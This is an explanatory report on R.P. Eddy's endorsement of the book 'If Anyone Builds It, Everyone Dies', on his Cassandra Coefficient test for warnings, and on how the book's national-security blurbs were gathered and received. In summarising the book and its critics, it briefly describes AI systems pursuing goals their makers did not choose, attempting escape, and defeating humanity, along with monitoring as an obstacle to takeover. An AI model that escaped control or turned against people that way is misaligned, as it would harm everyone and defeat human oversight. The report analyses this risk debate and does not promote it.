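# R.P. Eddy's endorsement of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and his warnings about AI

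## Who is R.P. Eddy, and what did he say about the book?

R.P. Eddy is an American former diplomat and White House official who founded and runs Ergo, a private intelligence firm. In 2025 he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human at almost every mental task, would kill everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and Soares is its president. Eddy's endorsement is a blurb, a short text that authors or publishers request before publication to promote a book. It was published in three versions, the longest of which has 52 words and the others fewer than half as many each. Eddy had already written about Yudkowsky in *Warnings* (2017), a book on how to recognise true predictions of disaster. He wrote it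 with Richard Clarke, a former government colleague, and it presented Yudkowsky as someone the world might be wrong to ignore.

### From the White House to Ergo

Some months before the book came out, MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* described Eddy as "Director of the White House National Security Council" under Bill Clinton, with a background in counterterrorism. Eddy did not run the council, though most readers would take that description to mean that he did.

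Congress created the National Security Council in 1947 to advise the president on how domestic, foreign and military policy fit together. The president chairs it, and the national security adviser directs its staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022). Under Clinton, the adviser was first Anthony Lake and then Samuel Berger. The staff work in offices, each covering a region or subject, and "director" is a rank within them, below senior director. The Clinton Presidential Library's *Inventory for FOIA Request 2006-0648-F* (2010), an archivists' guide to papers on the 1996 bombing of American troops' housing in Saudi Arabia, lists staff at these ranks. In the Transnational Threats office, Clarke was national coordinator, Steven Simon was senior director and Daniel Benjamin was director. In the Defense Policy office, Robert Bell was senior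 director and Steven Andreasen was director.

Eddy almost certainly worked for Clarke. The Clinton Presidential Library's *Guide to Textual Holdings* (2020) lists an "Eddy, Randolph" among the 19 staff of Transnational Threats, which Clarke headed from 1998 to January 2001. The first initial matches, and Eddy later wrote a book with Clarke. The office dealt with terrorism, narcotics, transnational crime, war crimes, sanctions and other issues that cross regions. A director there was close to the work of judging threats but did not set the council's policy. The book's publicity gives Eddy's title as "former Director, White House, National Security Council", which is accurate but easy to misread as meaning he ran the council.

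Eddy was also chief of staff to Richard Holbrooke, the US ambassador to the United Nations, and senior adviser to Bill Richardson, the secretary of energy, according to Ergo's *R.P. Eddy*. He then worked for the UN as senior policy officer to Secretary-General Kofi Annan, and helped design the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Blackbird.AI's *R.P. Eddy*, a longer biography from a company that tracks disinformation, says he led the process behind the first White House policy on pandemic diseases, drafted the Security Council's first resolution on HIV/AIDS, and helped oversee the security of the US nuclear weapons complex. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, he founded the Center for Policing Terrorism, which advised the New York and Los Angeles police. Both biographies are promotional and probably follow Eddy's own account of his role, but they correct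 MIRI's summary by showing that disease takes up at least as much of his career as terrorism does.

In business, Eddy was a managing director at the Gerson Lehrman Group, which puts clients in touch with experts, and a team leader at the consultancy Monitor Group. His current firm, Ergo, sells intelligence and advice to governments and corporations. Ergo's *Leadership* lists the firm's advisers, who include a former White House national security adviser, a former chief of the British Secret Intelligence Service and a former chief strategy officer of the CIA. Eddy also heads an investment firm, Four Rivers, and the Cassandra Foundation. Neither biography mentions any work on AI, and the closest thing to it is a neuroscience degree from Brown University. He has long experience weighing dangers for people in power, but no evident technical expertise on whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right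 about AI.

### What the book claims and demands

Yudkowsky and Soares write that if any company or group, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and today's understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. They say they are not exaggerating. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI will develop goals its makers did not choose, and that those goals will bring it into conflict with people. People would lose that conflict, they write, and it "wouldn't even be close". They call this the default outcome but think it can be avoided, because nobody has built a superintelligence yet and governments can still prevent anyone from doing so.

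The book therefore demands a halt. *Resources for Chapter 13*, part of the book's online notes, calls for humanity to "globally ban advanced AI development for a long period of time" and describes this as the only real path forward. Elsewhere on the book's website, the authors acknowledge that a ban would provide only limited time, because a monitoring regime cannot last forever, and that humanity will eventually need another way out.

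They have also sketched what a ban would involve, in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Each state would undertake not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone within its borders from developing it. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce one, so the restrictions begin well short of it. They use the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model as a measure of its scale:

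- Above 10²⁴ operations, states would forbid training altogether.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to report the run in advance to a new international agency, which could watch it and order a pause.
- Below 10²², anyone could train a model without approval.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, states would also have to move every cluster of AI chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities open to inspection by the agency. Sixteen of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to far more than the largest companies. The agency's executive council could make exceptions by a two-thirds vote for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The authors present the numbers as best guesses and say they are not experts in international law. MIRI's *Summary* of the proposed agreement explains that the central prohibition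 is modeled on the first article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In a footnote to the draft that bears directly on Eddy's blurb, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that some governments might prefer to begin with smaller steps, which would let AI research continue for now but keep open the option of shutting it down. They advise against this because they think the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and doubt that it will become much clearer before it is too late. MIRI's governance researchers are nevertheless working on such proposals in case governments choose that route.

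### Three wordings of one blurb

Eddy's endorsement appears in three versions. MIRI posted one before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published. Another is on the praise page of the book's website. The third and longest is on Penguin's Australian page for the book, and the same text is on its New Zealand page for the e-book.

| Part of the blurb | MIRI's post | Book's website | Penguin's pages |
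|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "I wish this wasn't real." | "This is our warning." | "Silicon Valley calls it inevitable. Your survival instinct knows better." |
| The danger | (none) | (none) | "Humanity is funding its own delete key", then "an unblinking intelligence that never sleeps, never stops, perfectly indifferent" |
| Turn to the reader | (none) | (none) | "Wonder-time is over; this is our warning." |
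| Instructions | "Read today. Circulate tomorrow. Demand the guardrails." | the same | the same |
| Close | "I'll keep betting on humanity, but first we must wake up." | the same | the same |

The last two rows, 18 words in total, appear in all three versions. The website's text is the end of Penguin's, cut at a semicolon. MIRI's first sentence expresses a private regret in place of the public warning in the other two. It is unknown whether Eddy rewrote the opening or an editor chose between drafts. The endorsement from Jon Wolfsthal, a former arms-control official, is also rather different in MIRI's post and on the website.

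The short versions of Eddy's endorsement omit everything he said about the danger itself. In the long version, he disputes the technology industry's claim that AI is inevitable and points out that people are paying for it. He also describes a machine that never tires and does not care about human beings, which gives at least a brief account of why it might kill them. The short versions do not mention AI and could equally describe a book on pandemics or climate change. Even the long version refers only to "an unblinking intelligence", and no version names the authors or comments on their argument. Journalists are still most likely to pick up the short wording, since the authors include it among the quotations in their *Media Kit*. Penguin's UK page for the paperback leaves Eddy out and quotes only the actor Stephen Fry.

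### Guardrails or a halt?

Eddy's warning is close to the book's. A "delete key" for humanity is an image of extinction, and indifference, rather than malice, fits the book's argument about machines with goals of their own. But the image is weaker than the book's thesis, because someone has to press a delete key, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares hold that building a superintelligence is enough to cause extinction.

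Eddy gives no probability or timetable. The "today" and "tomorrow" in his blurb refer to when to read the book and pass it on. On the same praise page, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a 70% chance that the reader would one day admit that everyone should have listened to the authors. The writer Scott Alexander thought that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth of ability, could be only a few years away.

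"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" calls for a halt. Eddy tells readers to demand "the guardrails" but does not say what they are, and he does not mention a halt, a ban or a treaty in any of the three versions.

Eddy may have meant the book's own programme. He wrote "the guardrails", as if the reader would find them in the book, and a blurb is too short to set out a treaty. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, uses the same word on the praise page, where he commends the book's "important proposals for global guardrails", even though he doubts that AI is heading towards human extinction. The opening of Eddy's long version also supports this reading. He denies that the technology is inevitable, so he presumably thinks people could decide against it. He also calls it humanity's delete key, and it would be odd to say that while asking only for the technology to be made safer.

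But in discussions of AI policy, "guardrails" usually means something milder, namely rules for a technology that companies continue to develop. The actor Patton Oswalt uses the word this way on the same page, where he says that AI is coming, that it is "too late to stop it", and that people should therefore demand "real guardrails". If Eddy meant the same thing, he accepted the authors' diagnosis but asked for the sort of smaller step that they advise governments not to settle for.

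His closing sentence fits either reading. "I'll keep betting on humanity" might express confidence that people will stop in time, which the authors also think possible, or equally that people will manage the technology once they take it seriously. He makes the bet conditional by adding "but first we must wake up", but he doesn't specify what action it depends on.

The milder reading is safer to attribute to Eddy because it relies only on the words he used. Counting him as a supporter of a worldwide ban requires an inference from what appears alongside his blurb. The best textual evidence for that stronger reading, the line about inevitability, is also missing from the version the authors give the press.

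A later remark from Eddy could settle the matter, but few public statements by him about AI are on record. Web and news searches found none since the book came out in September 2025, though they could have missed a LinkedIn post or a broadcast interview.

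## Does the endorsement follow from Eddy's own test for warnings?

The endorsement partly follows from the test that Eddy and Richard Clarke set out in *Warnings* for deciding which predictions of disaster deserve more attention. Yudkowsky's warning scores well enough to justify recommending his book. But a good score is weak evidence that he is right, and it doesn't favour any particular remedy.

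### Seven past disasters and seven current warnings

Clarke and Eddy noticed that investigations after a disaster often found an expert who had predicted it but whose warning nobody in charge had acted on. They call such a person a Cassandra, after the woman in Greek myth who could foresee disasters but could not persuade anyone. The first half of the book covers Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the rise of ISIS, the Fukushima nuclear accident, Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, a mining disaster in West Virginia and the 2008 recession. In a talk for Big Think, Clarke said that in the Madoff case the analyst Harry Markopolos took formulas and charts to the Securities and Exchange Commission six times, but the lawyers he spoke to did not understand them.

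The second half of *Warnings* presents seven people who were warning of future disasters involving AI, pandemics, sea-level rise, nuclear winter, internet-connected devices, asteroid impacts and gene editing. Clarke and Eddy write that they "will not endorse" these predictions and leave the decision to the reader. Clarke was less careful when he promoted the book. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, he described the experts whose advice the world was neglecting as "very likely to be right".

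### The Cassandra Coefficient

The test, called the Cassandra Coefficient, has 24 factors under four components. Peter McCluskey names all 24 in his *Book review* on Bayesian Investor. Clarke's talks and other reviews show which component many of the factors belong to, and the placement of the rest is inferred from their names and order.

| Component | Factors |
|---|---|
| The warning | Response availability; initial occurrence syndrome; erroneous consensus; magnitude overload; outlandishness; invisible obvious |
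| The decision makers | Diffusion of responsibility; agenda inertia; complexity mismatch; ideological response rejection; profiles in cowardice; satisficing; inability to discern the unusual |
| The predictor | Proven technical expert; off-putting personality; data-driven; orthogonal thinker; questioners; sense of personal responsibility; high anxiety |
| The critics | Scientific reticence; personal or professional investment; non-expert rejection; "now is not the time" fallacy |

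Six of these matter most for AI:

- Initial occurrence syndrome is the assumption that something which has never happened never will.
- Outlandishness means that the prediction sounds too absurd to take seriously. Clarke's example is that people giggle when he asks them about an asteroid destroying a city.
- Complexity mismatch arises when decision makers cannot follow the reasoning and dislike depending on an expert whose skill they cannot judge.
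- An off-putting personality drives listeners away. Clarke thinks neglect makes this worse, because people who feel ignored become more strident.
- A data-driven expert draws the warning from evidence, and often runs the programme that collects it.
- Scientific reticence is reluctance to reach a judgement before the data are complete. Clarke treats it as a failing of critics, whereas Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a review for the National Defense University's press, connects it with the predictor.

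An analyst rates each component as high, medium, low or absent. Garber says Clarke and Eddy stress that this is a guide to subjective judgement, not a formula. He sometimes finds their faith in human judgement "quaint".

The meaning of a high score is less clear. Clarke and Eddy say it suggests that a person's warning is probably accurate but at risk of being ignored, which are separate claims. The reviewer for The Washington Times (2017) understandably took the score as a measure of whether people will accept a warning. The 13 factors under the first two components mostly describe why an audience fails to respond, and audiences ignore false warnings for many of the same reasons. Expertise, data and the quality of the critics' replies are more relevant to whether a warning is true.

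Clarke and Eddy wanted the government to do this kind of sifting permanently. They proposed a small National Warning Office in the Executive Office of the President, with a deliberately vague mandate to look for new threats across all departments. It would leave chronic problems such as obesity to others. It would be outside the intelligence community but could ask its agencies to collect and analyse information. For threats that looked credible, they recommended surveillance, hedging, mitigation and prevention. Garber mainly objects that they never explain how officials should weigh such threats against hostile states, which already take up most of their time.

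### What Clarke and Eddy wrote about Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky is the possible Cassandra of the AI chapter. Clarke and Eddy also wrote about him in a 2017 article for the technology news site GeekWire, drawing on their interviews with him. They describe him as a divisive figure with a simple thesis, that people must program a superintelligence correctly from the beginning because it will be too late to add safeguards once it can broadly rewrite itself. His remedy was "friendly AI", meaning AI with something like human ethics built in. He was fairly sure he would fail to achieve it.

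Yudkowsky told Clarke and Eddy that superintelligence might be five, forty or sixty years away and that nobody knew which. By the time anyone did know, he said, it would be too late to act. Clarke and Eddy add that no international body can track all the efforts to build superintelligence, some of which are covert. They ask whether Yudkowsky is a modern-day Cassandra but do not answer.

Eddy himself seems to have found the danger plausible. InsideHook's interview with him, *‘Warnings’ Delivered by New Book* (2017), lists a superintelligent computer that saw no efficient purpose for humanity among the things keeping him up at night. The wording is the interviewer's, but it makes his 2025 endorsement look less like a sudden conversion.

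McCluskey, who invests for a living, thinks Clarke and Eddy's book portrays Yudkowsky's concerns fairly well, apart from two mistakes. They claim that nearly every relevant expert expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, within seventy years, and that most expect it by 2040. McCluskey says fewer than half expect one at all. He suspects they confused it with human-level AI, which more experts expected, though with more doubt than Clarke and Eddy convey.

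McCluskey also objects to the statement that Yudkowsky envisions "a system of checks and balances" to keep AI's growth under control, comparing this to mice trying to control humans by the same method. The GeekWire article partly answers this, since it describes these measures as part of the AI's original design, meant to keep it benign as it rewrites itself. That is closer to Yudkowsky's idea than a set of outside bodies restraining a finished machine. Still, the phrase comes from politics and may show how Eddy pictured the solution. He used a similar image, "guardrails", in 2025.

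### Applying the test to AI

According to a reader's review on Goodreads (2017), Clarke and Eddy end each chapter on a current warning with a grid of ratings but give little explanation for them. The book's reviewers do not report the ratings for AI. The ratings below are this report's own application of the factors, not Clarke and Eddy's.

The warning rates high on Eddy's test. Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so initial occurrence syndrome applies fully. The prediction also sounds like science fiction. Clarke and Eddy's article compares it with *The Terminator* and quotes an AI programmer who thinks the reality would be much worse. Yudkowsky says everything is at stake, which is about as large as a threat can be.

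The decision makers also rate high, at least as of 2017. Responsibility was spread across many companies and governments. Complexity mismatch was severe because, as Clarke and Eddy point out in the book, even the builders of some AI systems could not fully explain the systems' decisions. They also describe waiting to see what happens as a form of satisficing, by which they mean addressing an issue without solving it.

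Yudkowsky rates only moderate as a predictor, and the test is hardest to apply here. He easily meets the temperament criteria. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* mentions his "polarizing style and extraordinary verbosity", and a New York Times reporter recalls, in a profile that Currier reposted, that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill him at 99.5%. He plainly feels a duty to speak. Before the 2025 book came out, he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that somebody had to say what was happening, even if it put some people off. But Clarke told an MIT audience, according to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, that a Cassandra must be a recognised expert who has studied the data and invites others to disprove it.

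"Data-driven" fits badly when the event has no precedent. Other people in Clarke and Eddy's book warned of things that had not happened in living memory but had happened before. There were records of a great tsunami on Japan's coast in the year 869. The climate scientist James Hansen could point to a period more than 115,000 years ago, only about 1°C warmer than today, when seas were 5 to 9 metres higher. Asteroids have struck the Earth many times. Yudkowsky had no earlier superintelligence to study, so in 2017 his case rested on reasoning about what a more intelligent entity would do. He and Soares now have more evidence. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of their book's online notes, treats the behaviour of existing AI systems, including early attempts to escape, as a warning that is already visible. This strengthens their case, but the behaviour of weak systems is only indirect evidence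 about much stronger ones.

Clarke says that Hansen answered critics who wanted more proof by asking whether they wanted him to melt Greenland repeatedly as an experiment. Yudkowsky could give a similar reply, because testing his prediction directly would mean building the thing he fears. This is a fair defence against scientific reticence, but it also means that he cannot openly invite people to disprove his prediction, which Clarke expects a Cassandra to do.

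The critics rate as moderate on this test. Clarke asks whether critics dispute the evidence or just dismiss the warning, and Yudkowsky has faced both kinds. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the evidence. It argues that the early-2000s arguments for a very fast rise in AI's abilities had significant gaps, and that later arguments for a slower rise persuaded a number of people. As for professional investment, AI companies have an obvious interest in rejecting Yudkowsky's conclusion. But some of their leaders now issue their own warnings, which the computer scientist Cal Newport calls misleading in PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), so a financial motive can no longer count only against the sceptics.

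### How much a good score is worth

McCluskey tried the test on Madoff, one of the authors' own successes. He judged that 10 of the 24 factors supported the warning, 8 clearly did not and 6 were unclear. Of the test's four components, he rated the warning and the critics low, the decision makers moderate and the predictor high. He concluded that he would have given the case fairly low priority, so on his reading the test would have failed, because the warning was true.

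Clarke and Eddy could answer that McCluskey weighted the components wrongly. Clarke calls the predictor the most important of the four, and McCluskey rated it high. Giving it more weight resolves the Madoff case reasonably well, but it weakens the argument for heeding the AI warning, where the predictor is weaker than the warning or the decision makers. McCluskey expected Clarke and Eddy to disagree with some of his ratings, but thought such disagreement shouldn't surprise them. It is a real weakness in a test that depends so much on the user. When he began applying the test to other warnings, including a joke one about "dihydrogen monoxide" (water), his answer each time was "maybe".

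A more basic problem is that Clarke and Eddy drew their factors from seven past cases they chose because the warner was right. Those cases can show what successful warners have in common, but not how many mistaken ones share the same traits. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 experts issue warnings and 20 are right. A test that picks out 90% of the true warnings and 30% of the false ones would select 18 true warnings and 294 false ones, so fewer than 6% of those selected would be right. Clarke and Eddy do discuss some failed predictions, such as the mass famines forecast for the 1970s, but McCluskey doubts that their advice would help anyone avoid similar errors.

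A better check would include failures from the start. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five well-known predictions, whether or not they had come true, beginning with those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. It is also hard to score people who give warnings because, as Meadows points out in discussing a book about Cassandra, those who listen may prevent the disaster, and a good warning will then look like a false alarm.

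The seven current warnings are a small test that the authors could not rig. One of them, about pandemics, came true within three years. Eddy told Big Think during COVID-19 that the pandemic was the most foreseeable catastrophe he could think of. The authors deserve credit for that warning, but its success is weak evidence for their judgment about AI because pandemics, unlike AI catastrophes, have happened many times.

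All this supports a modest use of the Coefficient, which Eddy himself described in 2017 as a way "to find the person you need to listen to more". Clarke's rule, which IBM's security blog quotes from a podcast, is that leaders should try to disprove a warning and, if they can't, keep an eye on it. Eddy's instructions to read the 2025 book and pass it on follow easily from that rule. His call for guardrails goes a little further but still matches the advice on hedging and prevention in his and Clarke's 2017 book. In the endorsement as a whole, however, Eddy gives up the neutrality of that book, in which he and Clarke declined to back any of the seven predictions.

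### From friendly AI to a halt

Yudkowsky's remedy has changed since Eddy interviewed him. In 2017 he wanted people to make superintelligence friendly from the start, and now he wants them not to build it. The change is smaller than it looks because he was already pessimistic. By 2022, Lawfare recounts, he had written that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (how to give an AI goals that are safe for people) and that survival was "unattainable". If nobody can make superintelligence safe, a halt is the obvious remaining option.

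This change is awkward for the test because it raises the score without adding evidence for the danger. Clarke and Eddy observe that decision makers become much less likely to act when a response is expensive. A worldwide halt would cost far more than research on friendly AI, so the warning is more likely to be neglected and scores higher. An expert on a threat may also not be an expert on the response. McCluskey found Hansen's views on how society would cope with flooded cities much weaker than his climate science. Yudkowsky and Soares concede a similar limit in their draft treaty.

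Eddy's earlier work also doesn't suggest that he would favour a halt. The Goodreads reviewer notes that Clarke and Eddy reject giving up technologies as a way to avoid disaster. In the GeekWire article, they wrote that people would almost certainly pursue superintelligence relentlessly, whatever Yudkowsky and others said. Eight years later, in the long version of his blurb, Eddy dismissed Silicon Valley's claim that superintelligence was inevitable. He may have changed his mind about what people can prevent, or only wanted a stronger opening line. His earlier work makes the milder reading of "guardrails" somewhat more likely.

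### Is the warning still unheeded?

Warwick, reviewing *Warnings*, objected that its Cassandras had been "anything but ignored". This was already true of Yudkowsky, and some of the people who listened to him most closely went on to build the AI he feared. He and Soares recall in the 2025 book, as quoted in an online *Book review*, that they introduced the founders of DeepMind to their first major funder. Sam Altman has called Yudkowsky critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

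Clarke and Eddy divide a successful response to a warning into hearing it, believing it and acting on it. By 2026 the public had heard the warning about AI, and many people at least partly believed it. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

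Legislation has lagged behind. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI by early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had also introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence, which comes close to the book's demand, but Congress had not passed it.

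Clarke and Eddy count a warning as unheeded if it receives only a token or inadequate response, so Yudkowsky's may still qualify. But whether a response is adequate depends on how great the danger is. Someone who thinks he is wrong could conclude from the same bills that Congress has given him more attention than he deserves.

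## What did national-security endorsers add to the book's reception?

The national-security endorsers showed that people with serious government careers would put their names to a book with a blunt title. No good evidence shows that they changed how reviewers or officials judged its argument. They also disagreed with one another, and only one called the case for near-certain extinction compelling.

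### From near-certain annihilation to open doubt

| Endorser | Relevant office | On the danger | On the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Wolfsthal | Senior director for arms control, National Security Council, under Obama | Finds the case for almost certain annihilation compelling | Wants governments to act together |
| R.P. Eddy | Director on the council's staff under Clinton | Calls AI humanity's "delete key", in his long version only | Wants "the guardrails" |
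| Fiona Hill | Senior director on the council's staff under Trump | Calls the book serious and its analysis chilling | Praises its plea to "step back from the brink" |
| Suzanne Spaulding | Under secretary, Department of Homeland Security | Calls the issue "incredibly serious" but says readers need not agree with the predictions | Wants people to pay attention |
| Jack Shanahan | First director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center | Doubts that the current path leads to extinction | Wants precautions and "global guardrails" |

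Shanahan is the only one of the five who held an office focused on AI. He led Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI, and later ran the Joint AI Center, which coordinated the use of AI across the armed forces. Wolfsthal's background is in nuclear weapons, but by 2025 he directed work on global risk, including AI, at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists. Hill is a specialist on Russia, and Spaulding ran what is now the government's main cybersecurity agency.

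Hill praises the book warmly. She summarises the authors' view that a powerful AI would have no need for humanity and could easily eliminate it, but she doesn't say whether they are right. Her admiration for their plea to step back from the brink suggests that she thinks the danger is real. Shanahan is more open about his doubts, and adds that they "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part". He suspects himself of something close to what Clarke and Eddy call initial occurrence syndrome.

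In his long blurb, Eddy takes a view of the danger close to Wolfsthal's, but he gives no view of it in his short ones. His proposed response is closest to that of Shanahan, the most sceptical of the group, because both ask for guardrails. None of the five endorsers calls for a halt in a blurb.

Two other endorsers added little. Emma Sky, a senior fellow at Yale's Jackson School of Global Affairs, called the book a "stark and urgent warning". Brooke Taylor, who heads a company called Defending Our Country, contributed one sentence saying that nobody can win an AI war, but AI war isn't the book's subject.

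### What the shorter versions leave out

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a full page of praise and a shorter selection. Most of the differences in the shorter version make the endorsers sound closer to the authors' views.

Wolfsthal begins his longer text by complaining that policy debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at a dangerously low level. He then argues that AGI's imagined benefits mean nothing if it leads to annihilation, and says in passing that Yudkowsky and Soares make a compelling case that it almost certainly will. Only that aside and a call for government action remain in the short selection, which also replaces "AGI" with "superhuman AI". The new term matches the book better, since Yudkowsky and Soares avoid "AGI", but it changes what Wolfsthal wrote. The biggest loss is his point that companies' incentives to keep going will prevail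 unless governments recognise the risks and act collectively, which is where his experience of arms control is most useful.

The short version of Shanahan's endorsement omits his statement that the book is valuable "regardless of where one stands" on its central argument, because it reminds readers that every transformative technology has brought both promise and peril. He was treating AI as the latest of these technologies, whereas the authors think it is unlike any of them. To their credit, they kept his doubt about extinction in every version. They were less fair to Spaulding, whose short version says that the issue demands attention but omits her remark that readers don't have to agree with the book.

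Wolfsthal and Shanahan may have written their short texts first, rather than leaving material out of longer ones. MIRI posted the short texts in June 2025, and the two could have expanded them afterwards.

### How MIRI gathered the endorsements

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, gave advance copies of the book to many people over a couple of months. He had thought that many people took the extinction threat seriously but that few would say so publicly. The response from national-security professionals surprised him most, and contacts in Washington were surprised that Shanahan had given a blurb. But MIRI reported that many members of Congress, executive-branch officials and their staff declined to comment publicly, often after praising the book in private.

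A week or so later, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares reported how different groups had responded. Cold emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey got few replies, and most people who work in AI declined to comment. He thought MIRI had approached only seven national-security professionals. Five gave strong praise, Shanahan gave a qualified statement, and the seventh said they had no time, which Soares suspected might be a polite refusal.

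"Strong praise" may not mean agreement with the book's thesis. MIRI had just published blurbs from four of these people, and Soares singled out only Shanahan's as qualified. He therefore presumably counted Spaulding's as strong, and she did praise the book strongly, but she did not endorse its thesis.

Soares also asked a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a failed California bill on AI safety, which endorsements would most impress people in Washington. The friend said the blurbs were changing their sense of what people there were willing to say. Soares took this as support for his view that advocates should speak bluntly about extinction instead of hiding behind milder worries.

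### Are solicited endorsements evidence?

When MIRI announced the endorsements, some readers objected that these were filtered evidence, selected because they favoured a conclusion. An organisation that sends a book to enough famous people will get praise from some of them, and the public never sees the refusals.

Others replied that filtered evidence can still be informative, since employers learn something from calling referees even though job applicants choose them. The objectors reasonably answered that an applicant must choose from the few people who have worked with them and know them well, whereas a publisher can choose from a great many people with no special knowledge of the subject.

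Soares's numbers are useful here because they imply that MIRI approached only a few people. Suppose that only one in ten national-security professionals would have given a blurb. If MIRI had picked seven at random, the chance of getting six or more blurbs would be 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷, or about 1 in 156,000. If half would have given one, the chance would be 1 in 16. So many of the sort of people MIRI approached were probably willing to give a blurb. But MIRI did not pick at random, and its staff could have guessed who would be receptive.

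National-security endorsers reportedly mostly did not add to the book's reception. A staff member said at the time that the staff had chosen people whose endorsements would be useful, often without knowing their opinions on AI, and had expected Shanahan and Spaulding to disagree strongly with the book. The staff member would have expected Eddy, by contrast, to agree with it, though not to provide a blurb.

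This shows that a blunt message about extinction was more acceptable in these circles than MIRI had assumed. It is much weaker evidence that the message is true. Praise supports the book's thesis only to the extent that the endorsers would have been less likely to give it if the thesis were false, and someone who can't assess the technical argument would be about as likely to praise the book either way. Even a defender of the endorsements conceded that they were very weak evidence that the book was right. On publication day, MIRI (2025) did not expect everyone to agree with every claim and described getting people to talk about the situation as one of the book's primary goals, which endorsements from doubters also serve.

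An endorsement carries more weight when the endorser had no earlier tie to the cause or had a reputation to lose. Eddy had an earlier tie, because he had interviewed Yudkowsky for *Warnings* and presented him as a possible Cassandra, so his endorsement partly repeated an old interest. He also had a reputation to lose, since he sells judgement about risk to governments and companies. But he had already taken the bigger step in 2017, when far fewer people in his profession were discussing superintelligence. His blurb is some evidence that he became more worried over the next eight years, but it is very little evidence about AI itself.

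Wolfsthal was not a complete outsider either. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) ran an 18-month project on AI and global risk with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president, Max Tegmark, also endorsed the book. The project ended in May 2026, so it must have begun around November 2024, some months before MIRI published Wolfsthal's blurb. Shanahan is the most credible of the five because he knows the field, MIRI expected him to disagree, and he had a reputation in the military to protect. But he is also the one who doubts the book's conclusion.

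### Did reviewers take any notice?

Kraus (2025) mentions no endorser in his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. If the endorsers' names influenced any reviewer, Lawfare would be a likely place to see it, because it covers national-security law and many of its readers would know of Spaulding or Wolfsthal. Kraus instead asks how hard it is to give an AI safe goals, whether a hostile AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence.

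First, he thinks the book leans too heavily on an analogy with evolution, which had no engineer who could pause the process and run tests. He also thinks AI systems might help people make later systems safe. Second, he says that tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories, along with constant monitoring by other AIs, would put real obstacles in the way of a takeover. Third, he finds it implausible that, in the book's fictional scenario, an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, arrives in a world with no serious AI regulation.

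Kraus concludes that the thesis is unproven but that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. This is roughly Shanahan's position, and he reached it by examining the argument.

*More Was Possible*, Collier's hostile review for Asterisk magazine, discusses people who recommended the book, but they are the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz. Collier worries about superintelligence herself. Her main objection is that the book never defends an assumption its argument needs, that AI will leap quickly from below human ability to far above it. Without that leap, she argues, people would have more than one chance to get safety right. The book gives the idea two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on such a leap. An arms-control official's approval doesn't help settle that dispute.

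The reviewer for The Argument was more sympathetic, agreeing with about half of the book and calling it very important, though maddening to read. The reviewer begins by setting aside the authors' personalities and the cultural moment, reasoning that only the truth of the central claim matters, which would make endorsements irrelevant too.

Transformer's review mentions "glowing testimonials from a wide range of prominent figures", without naming any, but still concludes that the book's style prevents it from being an effective warning. The review ends by calling Yudkowsky a potential Cassandra, as Clarke and Eddy had eight years earlier, but doesn't mention either of them.

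The closest thing to a sign of influence is a remark on a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace podcast about foreign policy. Introducing Soares in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), host Jon Bateman told listeners they might be surprised by the range of prominent figures who thought him worth hearing. Bateman may have had the endorsements in mind. Wolfsthal also helped more directly. A Washington bookshop advertised him as Soares's interviewer at an event ten days after publication.

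In its fundraising appeal at the end of the year, MIRI (2025) listed among the book's successes "strong blurbs" from a retired three-star general and several "former directors of the White House National Security Council". The general is Shanahan, whose statement Soares had called qualified, and the second phrase repeats the misleading description of Eddy's old job. MIRI also reported that the book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list and that several members of Congress said it had a valuable impact on their thinking. It credited the book with this, not the endorsers, and said it was too early to assess the impact confidently. Representative Brad Sherman held the book up at a congressional hearing and recommended it, but he drew attention to its title.

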